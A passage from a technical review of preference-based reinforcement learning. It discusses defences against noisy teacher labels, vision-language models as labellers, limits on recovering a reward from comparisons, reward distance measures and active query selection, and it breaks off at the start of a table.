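PEBBLE again did better with ties and skips, on all three tasks. Meta-Reward-Net did slightly worse with them on Quadruped and clearly worse on Hammer. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 194 for PEBBLE on Quadruped with the errorless teacher. Ties probably help PEBBLE on hard tasks, but these results do not show that they help preference-based learners in general.

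The short-sighted teacher largely ignores the first 40 steps of a 50-step clip, but it harmed PEBBLE less than one might expect. In steady walking, the end of a clip looks much like its beginning, so a judgement based on the last ten steps is usually right for the whole clip.

### Limiting the force of a wrong label

A simple defence is label smoothing, which replaces the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05). In *B-Pref*, it brought only a marginal gain for PEBBLE on Walker with the mistaken teacher. *B-Pref* took the idea from the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, but that method changes the prediction rather than the label, by assuming that a tenth of all answers are random. The two changes have very different effects on a wrong label. If the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.99 and the teacher names the other one, the plain loss produces a correction of size 0.99. Smoothing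 reduces this only to 0.94, while the 2017 assumption reduces it to about 0.15, because the surprising answer could now be a random one.

Cheng and colleagues compared several defences, all added to PEBBLE, using a teacher that flipped 30 per cent of its labels. Label smoothing again did little. Compared with PEBBLE alone, it raised success on Button Press from 22 per cent to 28 but lowered it on Hammer from 9 per cent to 4. Replacing the cross-entropy with the mean absolute error raised success to 71 per cent on Button Press and 18 per cent on Hammer. With this loss, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no influence on training, so the result fits the explanation above. They did not include the 2017 assumption itself in the comparison.

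The other option is to remove suspicious labels. Adaptive denoising training drops a gradually increasing share of high-loss labels, in this case up to 30 per cent. It reached 74 per cent on Button Press and 38 per cent on Hammer. The 30 per cent limit happened to equal the true error rate, which would be unknown with a human teacher.

### RIME

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, also removes suspicious labels, but it computes its own cut-off. It relies on the common observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so wrong labels tend to have a high loss early in training.

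The cut-off comes from a short derivation. Suppose that the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives the better segment a probability of at least e<sup>−ρ</sup>, and the other segment at most 1 − e<sup>−ρ</sup>. If the teacher wrongly names the other segment, the loss is at least

$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With ρ = 0.1, for example, a flipped label has a loss of at least 2.35. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted as correct in the previous update. It also adds a margin to the cut-off, because new kinds of behaviour can raise the loss on correct labels. The margin is between one and three standard deviations of the loss and shrinks during training.

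The learner trains on labels whose loss is below the lower cut-off. If the loss exceeds 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), which means the model gives the teacher's choice a probability of less than one in a thousand, the learner reverses the label before training on it. It leaves labels between the two limits out of the update, but may accept them later as the reward model changes.

This kind of filter depends on the accuracy of its reward model, and a new model with random weights would discard correct labels along with wrong ones. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the exploration reward. PEBBLE resets its critic when exploration ends, and performance then drops sharply, especially with noisy labels. RIME keeps the critic because the reward model is already consistent with it.

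Cheng and colleagues tested RIME at five error rates up to 30 per cent, with ten runs at each rate. The table shows averages over all five.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 692 | 211 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah (return) | 605 | 341 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 126 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press (success) | 50% | 43% | 43% | 86% |
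| Sweep Into (success) | 19% | 16% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer (success) | 26% | 11% | 6% | 42% |

RIME beat the other methods on every task except Cheetah, where it tied with PEBBLE. SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, which were designed to need fewer labels than PEBBLE, did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks. SURF probably did worse because its pseudo-labels reinforce the reward model's mistakes. The two methods' advantage with an errorless teacher may therefore not carry over to people.

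The filter and the early training of the reward model each make the other more effective. On Walker with 30 per cent errors, PEBBLE earned 431. Adding only the early training raised this to 483, adding only the filter raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741. On Button Press, which had far more labels, the filter alone produced most of the gain.

Errors still reduce RIME's performance. With 500 labels on Walker, its return fell from 909 at a 10 per cent error rate to 493 at 30 per cent, and doubling the labels raised it to 741. In the main comparison, every method received more labels at the higher error rates, up to 80,000 on Hammer. Random flips at rate ε multiply the average difference between labels for good and bad behaviour by 1 − 2ε, so a learner without a filter needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 1.6 times as many at 10 per cent, 6 times at 30 per cent and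 25 times at 40 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of the students' answers disagreed with a backflip reward that experts had written. RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels and did much better than PEBBLE. Some of the disagreements may not have been mistakes, since some students may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

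### TREND

Errors can build up in RIME because its filter depends on a reward model trained on the labels the filter selects. In *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025), three reward models select labels for one another. Each model ranks a batch of labels by loss, and the next model in the cycle trains on the 60 per cent with the lowest loss. The models start from different random weights and see the labels in a different order, so each is less likely to reinforce its own errors.

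On Hammer with 40 per cent of labels flipped, this selection raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60 to about 80 per cent. Out of every 100 labels, 60 of them correct, the learner keeps about 48 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, and discards the other 12 correct labels. When each model trained on its own selection, the agent did worse, though still better than with PEBBLE.

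TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase, then keeps training on them alongside its own experience. On Button Press, Drawer Open and Hammer, TREND achieved success rates of about 80 per cent or more at a 40 per cent error rate, over five runs each. PEBBLE and RIME did worse, even with the same demonstrations.

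Much of this result depends on the demonstrations. On Button Press with 40 per cent of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely. Using three models to select labels raised success to about 40 per cent, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90 per cent. The demonstration gives the agent error-free information about the task, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure what an agent can learn from noisy labels alone. Huang and colleagues note that the share of labels kept should ideally match the share that are correct. They kept 60 per cent, which is an exact match only at the highest error rate, 40 per cent. Performance on Hammer changed little when they kept between 50 and 65 per cent.

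### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model is a neural network, trained on images and text, that can answer written questions about pictures. It can replace the human teacher when nobody has written a reward function. Researchers still test such teachers mostly on tasks with a known reward, so they can check the labels.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduces each segment to a single image. The learner draws two images at random from the agent's experience and sends them to a model such as GPT-4V or Gemini with a one-sentence description of the goal. The model first describes how well each image meets the goal. Given that description in a second prompt, it then chooses the first image, the second, or no discernible difference. The learner drops queries labelled as having no discernible difference and otherwise proceeds as in PEBBLE. On seven tasks, including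 folding a cloth and straightening a rope, this worked better than asking the model to score each image. The method only suits tasks in which a single image shows how well the agent is doing, because an image cannot show speed or hesitation.

Researchers check such labels by comparing them with labels computed from the true reward for the same queries. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4 per cent of Gemini-1.5-Flash's labels on Drawer Open were wrong. With those labels, RL-VLM-F succeeded in about 20 per cent of attempts, or 40 per cent with a demonstration, while TREND succeeded in about 90 per cent. Huang and colleagues varied the starting position, which the original RL-VLM-F experiments had kept fixed. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the labels were wrong, and both methods struggled. Gemini-1.5-Flash dates from 2024, and newer models may judge robot behaviour better.

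*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines two teachers, both based on GPT-4o. One receives selected frames from each clip, and the other receives the states and actions as text. Each answers the same query several times, with the clips in varying order, and the majority answer becomes its label. The learner also computes a confidence for each label from the model's stated confidence and the share of answers that agree. If the two labels agree and at least one has high confidence, the learner accepts them. If they conflict, it favours the visual label when the clips look very different and the text-based label when their movements differ more. If neither label has high confidence, it treats the query as undecided.

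Judged against the labels of a program that used the benchmark's reward, PRIMT gave more correct labels than RL-VLM-F and left fewer queries undecided. Its agents came close to those trained with the program's labels on most of eight tasks and did better on two. PRIMT also uses a language model to generate example behaviour and altered copies of preferred clips, which the agents trained on the program's labels did not have, so the better results do not show that its labels were better than errorless ones. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* trains the policy directly on the vision-language model's preferences, so there is no reward model to compare with the true reward.

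These teachers' errors depend on what the clips show. In one Door Open query, the gripper touched the correct side of the handle in one clip and the hinge side in the other, and the text-based teacher rated them equal. In another, the door stayed shut in both clips, and the visual teacher could not choose, although only one gripper had moved steadily towards the handle. Wang and colleagues also compared the teachers' labels for 200 pairs of Button Press clips with human experts' labels. The visual teacher was generally more accurate when the clips looked more different, and the text-based teacher when their movements differed more.

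This pattern differs from the errors of both the noisy teacher and the mistaken one. The noisy teacher errs when two rewards are close, but two clips can look almost identical and still have very different rewards, for example when a gripper misses a handle by a centimetre. The mistaken teacher's random flips are independent, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh them. If a vision-language model makes the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind, repeating the query does not help, and the wrong labels are consistent with one another. The reward model can then fit them with a low loss, and filters such as those in RIME and TREND will accept them as correct.

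## What does it mean to recover the reward, and how much can comparisons reveal?

The experiments described so far mostly judge a learner by how well its agent performs, but recovering the reward can also mean matching the true reward's values, predicting labels on new queries, or ranking policies in the right order. A reward model that matches the values everywhere does all of these, but any other model may do some and fail at the rest.

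### Four kinds of recovery

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among four options, A to D, with true rewards of 10, 8, 2 and 0. A policy assigns a probability to each option, and a teacher who makes no errors compares pairs of options. The table shows four invented reward models.

| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Labels predicted | Ranks all policies correctly | True reward of the policy it favours |
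|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 25 | 21 | 9 | 5 | all | yes | 10 |
| Stretched | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | all | no | 10 |
| Shuffled | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | half | no | 10 |
| Trap | 10 | 8 | 2 | 11 | all without D | no | 0 |

The rescaled model is twice the true reward plus 5, so its values are wrong, but it ranks options and policies correctly. The stretched model ranks the options correctly but misranks some policies. Always choosing B earns a true reward of 8, and choosing A or D with equal probability earns 5 on average, but the model assigns these policies 3 and 5 respectively.

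The shuffled model gets three of the six pairs wrong, yet an agent trained on it still chooses A. If A became unavailable, the agent would choose D, the worst option. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar case to show that good behaviour in one environment is weak evidence of a correct reward model.

The trap model has the right values for three options. If D makes up one in a hundred of the options in the queries, the model predicts about 98 per cent of the labels correctly. An agent that maximises the model's reward chooses D and earns nothing. Regret is the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward, and here it is 10, the largest possible.

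### What unlimited labels leave open

More labels would reveal the trap model's error, but some errors remain however many labels the learner collects. The simplest is a constant added to the reward of every step, which comparing segments of equal length cannot reveal. Comparing segments of different lengths, *k* and *m* steps, would reveal a constant *c* because it changes the difference between their total rewards by (*k* − *m*)*c*, but *B-Pref* only compares segments of equal length.

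Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank if all episodes last equally long, since every policy gains the same amount. If episodes can end early, the constant can reverse which behavior is best. An agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal does best by getting there quickly. If 2 is added to every step, the agent receives +1 per step instead and does best by staying away from the goal.

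An errorless teacher's answer depends only on which sum is larger, so its labels on single options cannot separate the true reward from the stretched model. Comparing longer segments can separate them. The true reward ranks B chosen twice above A followed by D, with sums of 16 and 10, while the stretched model reverses that ranking, with sums of 6 and 10. How much the order reveals about the sizes of rewards therefore depends on which combinations of steps the environment allows.

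A noisy teacher reveals more than a noiseless one, because when a query is repeated, the share of times the teacher prefers one segment converges to the Bradley–Terry probability. If the teacher prefers A to B 88 per cent of the time, β times the difference in their rewards is about 2. The difference could be 2 with β = 1, or 1 with β = 2. If β is unknown but the same for every query, the reward is known only up to its scale, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

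In principle, the learner can even separate the rewards of single steps this way. Two segments of *k* steps that start one step apart share every step except the first of the earlier segment and the last of the later one, so the log-odds give the difference in reward between those two steps.

This works only if β is constant. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets the teacher's attention, and therefore β, vary between pairs. Any reward that orders the options correctly can then reproduce every choice probability exactly, given suitable values of β, so the comparisons reveal only the order. If the teacher may also favour one option by default, any reward fits the data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for a model that learns both a reward and a noise level for each language-model response. Comparisons alone cannot determine both,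 but they can when combined with judgements of how likely each response is to exceed two fixed quality thresholds.

Noisy labels are more informative than errorless ones only if there are a great many of them, which is consistent with the poor results with *B-Pref*'s noisy teacher. If the teacher picks the better segment 55 per cent of the time, the learner needs about 400 answers to the same query to distinguish this from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. When the segments' reward sums differ by 10 and β = 1, the teacher errs about once in 22,000 answers, so the learner would almost never see the errors that reveal the size of the difference. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a lower bound for learning from a finite number of noisy comparisons also depends on the ratio of noise to reward differences.

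The choice of pairs limits recovery too. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if the teacher follows a Bradley–Terry model, fitting one to unlimited data recovers the teacher's choice probabilities, but only for the kinds of pairs that occur in the data. If the teacher does not follow such a model, the fit minimises the average divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, with more weight on pairs that occur more often.

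The comparisons must also connect the items. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that the comparison graph must be strongly connected, which means that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Errorless labels never meet this condition because the worst item never wins, so the gaps between fitted scores grow without limit. If no comparisons link two groups of items, the data don't determine the offset between the groups' scores. A neural network will still output an offset, but it comes from how the network generalises.

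### When potential-based shaping cancels

Two reward functions can differ at almost every step and still have the same optimal policies. Potential-based shaping adds a term that depends on the states before and after a step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the potential Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum over *k* steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving γ<sup>*k*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>) − Φ(*s*₀). Over an infinite trajectory, the first term goes to zero, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect.

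Suppose a robot is either down or up, and its true reward is 1 for every step that ends with it up. The shaped version below uses a potential of −1 for up and 0 for down, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| down to down | 0 | 0 |
| down to up | 1 | 0.1 |
| up to down | 0 | 1 |
| up to up | 1 | 1.1 |

The best policy under both rewards is to get up and stay up. But the steps "down to up" and "up to up" are equally good under the true reward, while a Bradley–Terry model with the shaped reward predicts that the teacher prefers "up to up" with probability 0.73. Labels on clips that start in different states are therefore evidence against the shaped reward.

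Shaping cancels between two discounted segments of equal length if they start in states with the same potential and also end in states with the same potential. The methods in this report add up rewards within a segment without a discount, which leaves a further difference. The shaping term then sums to

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

so the intermediate states cancel only when γ = 1. This bears on the suggestion by Christiano and colleagues that their learned rewards were better shaped than the true ones. They compared clips with different starting states, and such labels tend to rule out shaping as they accumulate. Any helpful shaping probably came from the small number of labels or from the way the network generalised.

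*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a constant *c* to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of *c*/(γ − 1). However, the potential has to be zero in states that end an episode, so the equivalence does not hold there and the optimal policy can change.

### The identifiability theorems

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged, even with unlimited labels. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards that may depend on the next state, and a noisy teacher with a fixed, known β. A full trajectory begins in a starting state of the environment and never ends. A fragment can begin in any state and have any finite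 length, and the teacher compares fragments of different lengths.

| What the teacher compares | Teacher | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | noisy | only the reward of impossible transitions |
| Full trajectories | noisy | shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the reward of unreachable transitions |
| Fragments | errorless | at least the scale and the reward of impossible transitions; in some environments, everything except the order and sign of the rewards |
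| Full trajectories | errorless | at least the scale, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the reward of unreachable transitions |
| Probability distributions over full trajectories | errorless | exactly the scale, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the reward of unreachable transitions |

The result for errorless comparisons of full trajectories is only a lower bound on the ambiguity, so the actual ambiguity could be larger. For errorless comparisons of fragments, the ambiguity lies between the two limits in the table and depends on the environment.

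The strong result for noisy fragments relies on comparisons that the deep-learning methods never make. The theorem includes the empty fragment, whose return is zero. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment reveals the step's reward on an absolute scale, including the additive constant. Comparisons between segments of a single fixed length can't determine that constant. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

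The ambiguity left by noisy comparisons does not matter for an agent that stays in the same environment, because every reward that fits the data has the same optimal policies. But errorless comparisons can leave a harmful ambiguity if outcomes are random. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain B and a gamble that yields A or D with equal probability. B has the higher expected reward under the true reward, but the gamble does under the stretched model, and errorless comparisons of single outcomes cannot distinguish the two rewards.

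A new environment may allow transitions that were impossible before, and the labels don't constrain their reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) identifies this kind of ambiguity as the main obstacle to using learned rewards beyond imitation and reward design. Working within one environment, Nabail and colleagues accept this ambiguity in UBP2 and aim only for a reward that produces the same preferences as the true one.

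### Measures of recovery

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and energy use, researchers can measure the angle between the true weights *w* and the learned weights ŵ. Cosine alignment, *w*·ŵ / (‖*w*‖‖ŵ‖), is 1 when the weights point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the overall scale of either weight vector, but it does depend on the features' units. If the true weights on speed and energy use are (2, −1) and the learned weights are (2, 1), the alignment is 0.6. If energy is measured in a unit ten times smaller, its weights shrink to −0.1 and 0.1, and the alignment of the same two rewards rises to 0.995.

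Held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to labels it was not fitted to. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores −0.69. With a noisy teacher, even the true reward cannot reach zero. On a pair where the teacher picks the better segment 88 per cent of the time, the best possible average is −0.37. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) explains that likelihood accounts for the strength of a predicted preference, whereas accuracy counts only its direction. Both measures penalise a shaped reward that would train the same policy.

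Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore such differences. It first replaces a reward by a standard version that is the same for all its shaped variants. Let *m*(*s*) be the average reward of a step from state *s* when the action and the next state are random draws from fixed distributions, and let *m̄* be the average of *m* over randomly drawn states. The standardised reward of a step from *s* to *s*′ is then

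$$r_{\text{std}} = r(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar m\right)$$

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

In the example of the robot that can be down or up, with all four steps equally likely, the true and shaped rewards have a raw correlation of only 0.10. The average shaped reward is 0.05 for steps from down, 1.05 for steps from up, and 0.55 overall. The standardised shaped reward for "down to up" is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.05 − 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.5. All three averages are 0.5 for the true reward, so its standardised value is also 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. The two standardised rewards also match on the other three steps, at −0.5 for the two that end down and 0.5 for "up to up",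 so the EPIC distance is 0.

EPIC samples next states at random, regardless of whether they can follow the preceding state, so it evaluates a reward model on transitions that never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on such transitions, and proposes DARD, a distance that accounts for the environment's dynamics.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further with a family of distances that also depend on the environment. One version starts with each reward, subtracts the value of the current state under some fixed policy, adds the discounted value of the next state, and averages over possible next states. It then divides the result by its size to remove the scale, and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the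 same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low regret. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC distances avoid this problem because they are defined in terms of the environment.

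On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The STARC distance is harder to estimate in a continuous environment. In the Reacher task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. For the negated reward, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates were therefore in the right order, but their absolute values meant little.

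Normalised return, the measure in *B-Pref*, requires training a policy, so a low value can mean either a bad reward model or a failure to optimise a good one. The measure divides the agent's return by a baseline's, so it also depends on the true reward's zero point. Returns of 90 and 100 give a ratio of 0.9, but if a constant added to the reward raises both returns by 900, the ratio becomes 0.99. The ratio is misleading when returns are negative, since an agent that earns −5.57 against a baseline of −5.19 scores 1.07 although it did worse.

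Direct comparisons of learned and true rewards are less common. *B-Pref* (2021) plots both rewards at each step for agents trained with PEBBLE and a teacher that makes no errors. On Walker and Sweep Into, the curves rise and fall together, though their scales differ because a tanh function limits the reward model's output. The researchers call the match reasonably good but give no figure for it in their main analysis. The plots cover only the trained policy's own behaviour, so they do not show how accurate the reward model is elsewhere.

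Some newer papers measure numerically how well the reward is recovered. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) correlates learned with true rewards on six simulated robots, at different levels of label noise. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with different priorities, measures correlations over single states and also checks the ranking of whole trajectories and policies, because a model can do well on single states and still misrank whole behaviours. Conversely, in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned rewards were clearly less accurate in a firefighting task than in a road-network task, but they mostly preserved the original preferences on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses only trajectory rankings,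 since training a policy for every reward would take too much computation.

### How a small error leads to high regret

Let π* be the best policy under the true reward *r*, and π̂ the best policy under the reward model r̂. Since π̂ has at least as high a predicted return as π*, the regret satisfies

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \left[J_r(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\right] + \left[J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - J_r(\hat\pi)\right]$$

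The two terms on the right are the model's errors on the behaviour of the two policies. The formula does not include the average error on the training data. For the trap model, the error is 0 on A and 11 on D, so the formula bounds the regret at 11, and the actual regret is 10. The average error is 0.11 if D makes up one in a hundred of the options in the data, and 0.000011 if it makes up one in a million, but the regret is 10 in both cases. No fixed level of average error guarantees low regret unless the data cover everything the optimised policy might do.

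EPIC has the same weakness if the coverage distribution is too narrow. With no later states to shape, it depends only on the correlation between the two columns of rewards. When D makes up 1% of the options, the distance from the true reward is 0.16 for the trap model and 0.33 for the stretched one, although only the trap model leads to a bad choice. When all four options are equally common, the distances are 0.62 and 0.27. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that contains a factor *K*, which measures how much more often the optimal policies make some transition than the coverage distribution includes it. When *K* is very large, a small distance does not guarantee low regret.

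They tested this in PointMaze, where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one state far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. They also tested a reward fitted to simulated comparisons and one from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the average true return of agents trained on it.

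| Reward | Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture | True return | True return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

When measured on random or expert behaviour, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the reward fitted to comparisons does, but agents trained on Mirage do about as badly as those trained on the AIRL reward. A mixture of the two behaviours reveals the difference because it includes both getting past the wall and straying from the direct path. Mirage was designed to produce misleading measurements. The reward fitted to comparisons did well by every measure, though in a much simpler task than those in *B-Pref*.

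The AIRL result shows that a learned reward can look better than it is when judged by the agent that trained alongside it. That agent earned −5.1, slightly more than agents trained on the true reward, while new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward earned −30.7. The reward was apparently adequate for the transitions the first agent made but wrong elsewhere. Preference-based methods also train the policy and the reward model together, so a high return could hide the same fault. The model may reward a feature that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training clips, or it may be accurate only in the states its policy visits.

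*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports similar evidence from language models. In its experiments, a reward model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how much training improved the true reward. Training with reward models that were accurate on a standard dataset but inaccurate on the trained model's own outputs tended to raise the predicted reward without raising the true one.

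## How can the learner decide which comparison to ask for?

A reward model can be accurate on the pairs a teacher has labelled and still mislead the agent elsewhere, so it matters which pairs the learner sends to the teacher. The learner can form 499,500 pairs from 1,000 stored segments, far more than a teacher could label, and a budget of 1,400 queries covers fewer than three in a thousand of them.

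### The value of an answer

The best query is the one whose answer will improve the agent's behaviour most. Suppose the learner has a probability distribution over reward functions, based on its labels *D* so far. With no further labels, it should follow the policy with the highest return averaged over that distribution. The answer *y* to a query *q* changes the distribution and may change the best policy. The expected value of information is the average improvement:

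$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q, D)\,\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{r \mid D, q, y}\left[J_r(\pi)\right] - \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\left[J_r(\pi)\right]$$

In the earlier example, an agent chose among options A to D, with true rewards of 10, 8, 2 and 0. If the learner already knows that A is best, asking the teacher to compare C and D is useless, because the agent will choose A whatever the answer is.

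Christiano and colleagues said they would ideally use this measure, but left it to future work. It is hard to compute because it involves a maximum over policies. For a deep agent, finding each maximum takes a complete training run, and every candidate query needs one run per possible answer. If the learner needs 140 queries and considers ten candidates for each, with two possible answers per candidate, it has to train 2,800 agents to choose its queries.

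Ranking queries one at a time may not find the best sequence, because a later query could make the best next one redundant. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that finding the most informative sequence is in general NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. In practice, learners draw a pool of random candidate pairs, give each a score that is quick to compute, and ask for comparisons of the pairs with the highest scores.

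### Rules that ignore the reward model

Uniform sampling gives every pair the same chance of being chosen. It takes almost no computation, and errors in the reward model don't affect which pairs are chosen. But many labels go to pairs whose answers the model already predicts correctly.

Coverage-based sampling spreads the queries over the pool. The learner represents each pair as a vector *x* and looks for a set of centres such that no candidate lies far from its nearest centre. *B-Pref* uses a greedy version of this *k*-centre problem, which repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from the set *S* of those already chosen:

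$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x}\,\min_{x' \in S} \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The learner can repeatedly pick the candidate whose nearest chosen centre is farthest away. If five candidates lie at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line and the learner starts with 0, it next takes 10 and then 2. This spreads out the queries, and a reward model should predict a pair better if the teacher has labelled a similar one. But two clips can look far apart because of differences that have nothing to do with the task. The learner must also compute the distance from every candidate to every chosen centre, which slowed the query sessions in *B-Pref*.

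### Rules that use the model's uncertainty

The other rules need a set of *M* plausible reward functions, such as the networks in an ensemble. For a given query, reward function *m* gives a probability *p*ₘ that the teacher will prefer the first segment. The average of these probabilities is p̄.

Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the answer is:

$$h(\bar p) = -\bar p\log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

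The entropy of the predicted answer is 1 bit when p̄ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p̄ approaches 0 or 1. Selecting pairs by entropy takes the least computation of the model-based rules, because it can use a single network. It can't distinguish a pair the learner knows to be equally good from a pair it knows nothing about, since p̄ is 0.5 for both.

Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the predictions:

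$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2$$

If every network predicts 0.5, the variance across their predictions is zero. The variance is high only where the labels collected so far are consistent with different predictions. The drawback is that the learner has to train *M* networks.

Volume removal comes from robotics, where Sadigh and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The "volume" is the probability spread over the possible weights. Each of the *M* reward functions starts with a weight of 1/*M*. When an answer arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability the function gave to the answer. If the teacher picks the first segment, the weights now add up to p̄, so the answer has removed 1 − p̄. This happens with probability p̄. Adding the corresponding term for the second segment gives the expected removal:

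$$\bar p(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\bar p = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

The volume removal score depends only on p̄ and peaks at 0.5, so it ranks pairs of segments in the same order as the entropy of p̄. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with two identical segments is therefore a global optimum, although its answer reveals nothing. They concluded that volume removal works in practice only because the optimiser that designs the robot's trajectories tends to get stuck at other solutions. If the learner instead picks from a pool of recorded clips, identical segments are rare, but the pool may well contain nearly identical ones, such as two clips of a robot lying on the floor.

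Information gain, which Bıyık and colleagues proposed instead, is the expected reduction in the entropy *H* of the distribution over rewards. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trace the idea to research on experimental design from the 1950s. It has two equivalent forms:

$$H(r) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(r \mid y)\right] = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_r\left[H(y \mid r)\right]$$

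To compute the left side, the learner would have to update its whole distribution for each possible answer. The right side needs only predictions of the answer, and with *M* sampled reward functions it becomes

$$h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward exactly, because the teacher's choices are partly random. The computation required is of the same order as for volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) notes that a choice between two segments can provide at most 1 bit of information.

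Bıyık, Palan and colleagues give the example of a robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To split the range in half, the robot would ask for a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would exclude half of the speeds, but no person can see the difference. Information gain favours options that are easier to tell apart, because the second term is large when the teacher would be guessing.

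They also proved that choosing queries greedily by information gain is not much worse than planning the whole sequence. If the learner picks from a finite set and computes each query's information gain exactly, it gets at least 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence after ln(1/ε) times as many queries, or 2.3 times as many for 90 per cent. The guarantee covers information about the reward, which may not matter to the agent's behaviour. In the same framework, the learner can subtract a penalty for the effort of answering from each query's information gain and stop when no query has a positive balance.

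### Four queries compared

Suppose the learner has narrowed the reward down to two equally likely hypotheses. The table shows the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment under each hypothesis, and the resulting scores.

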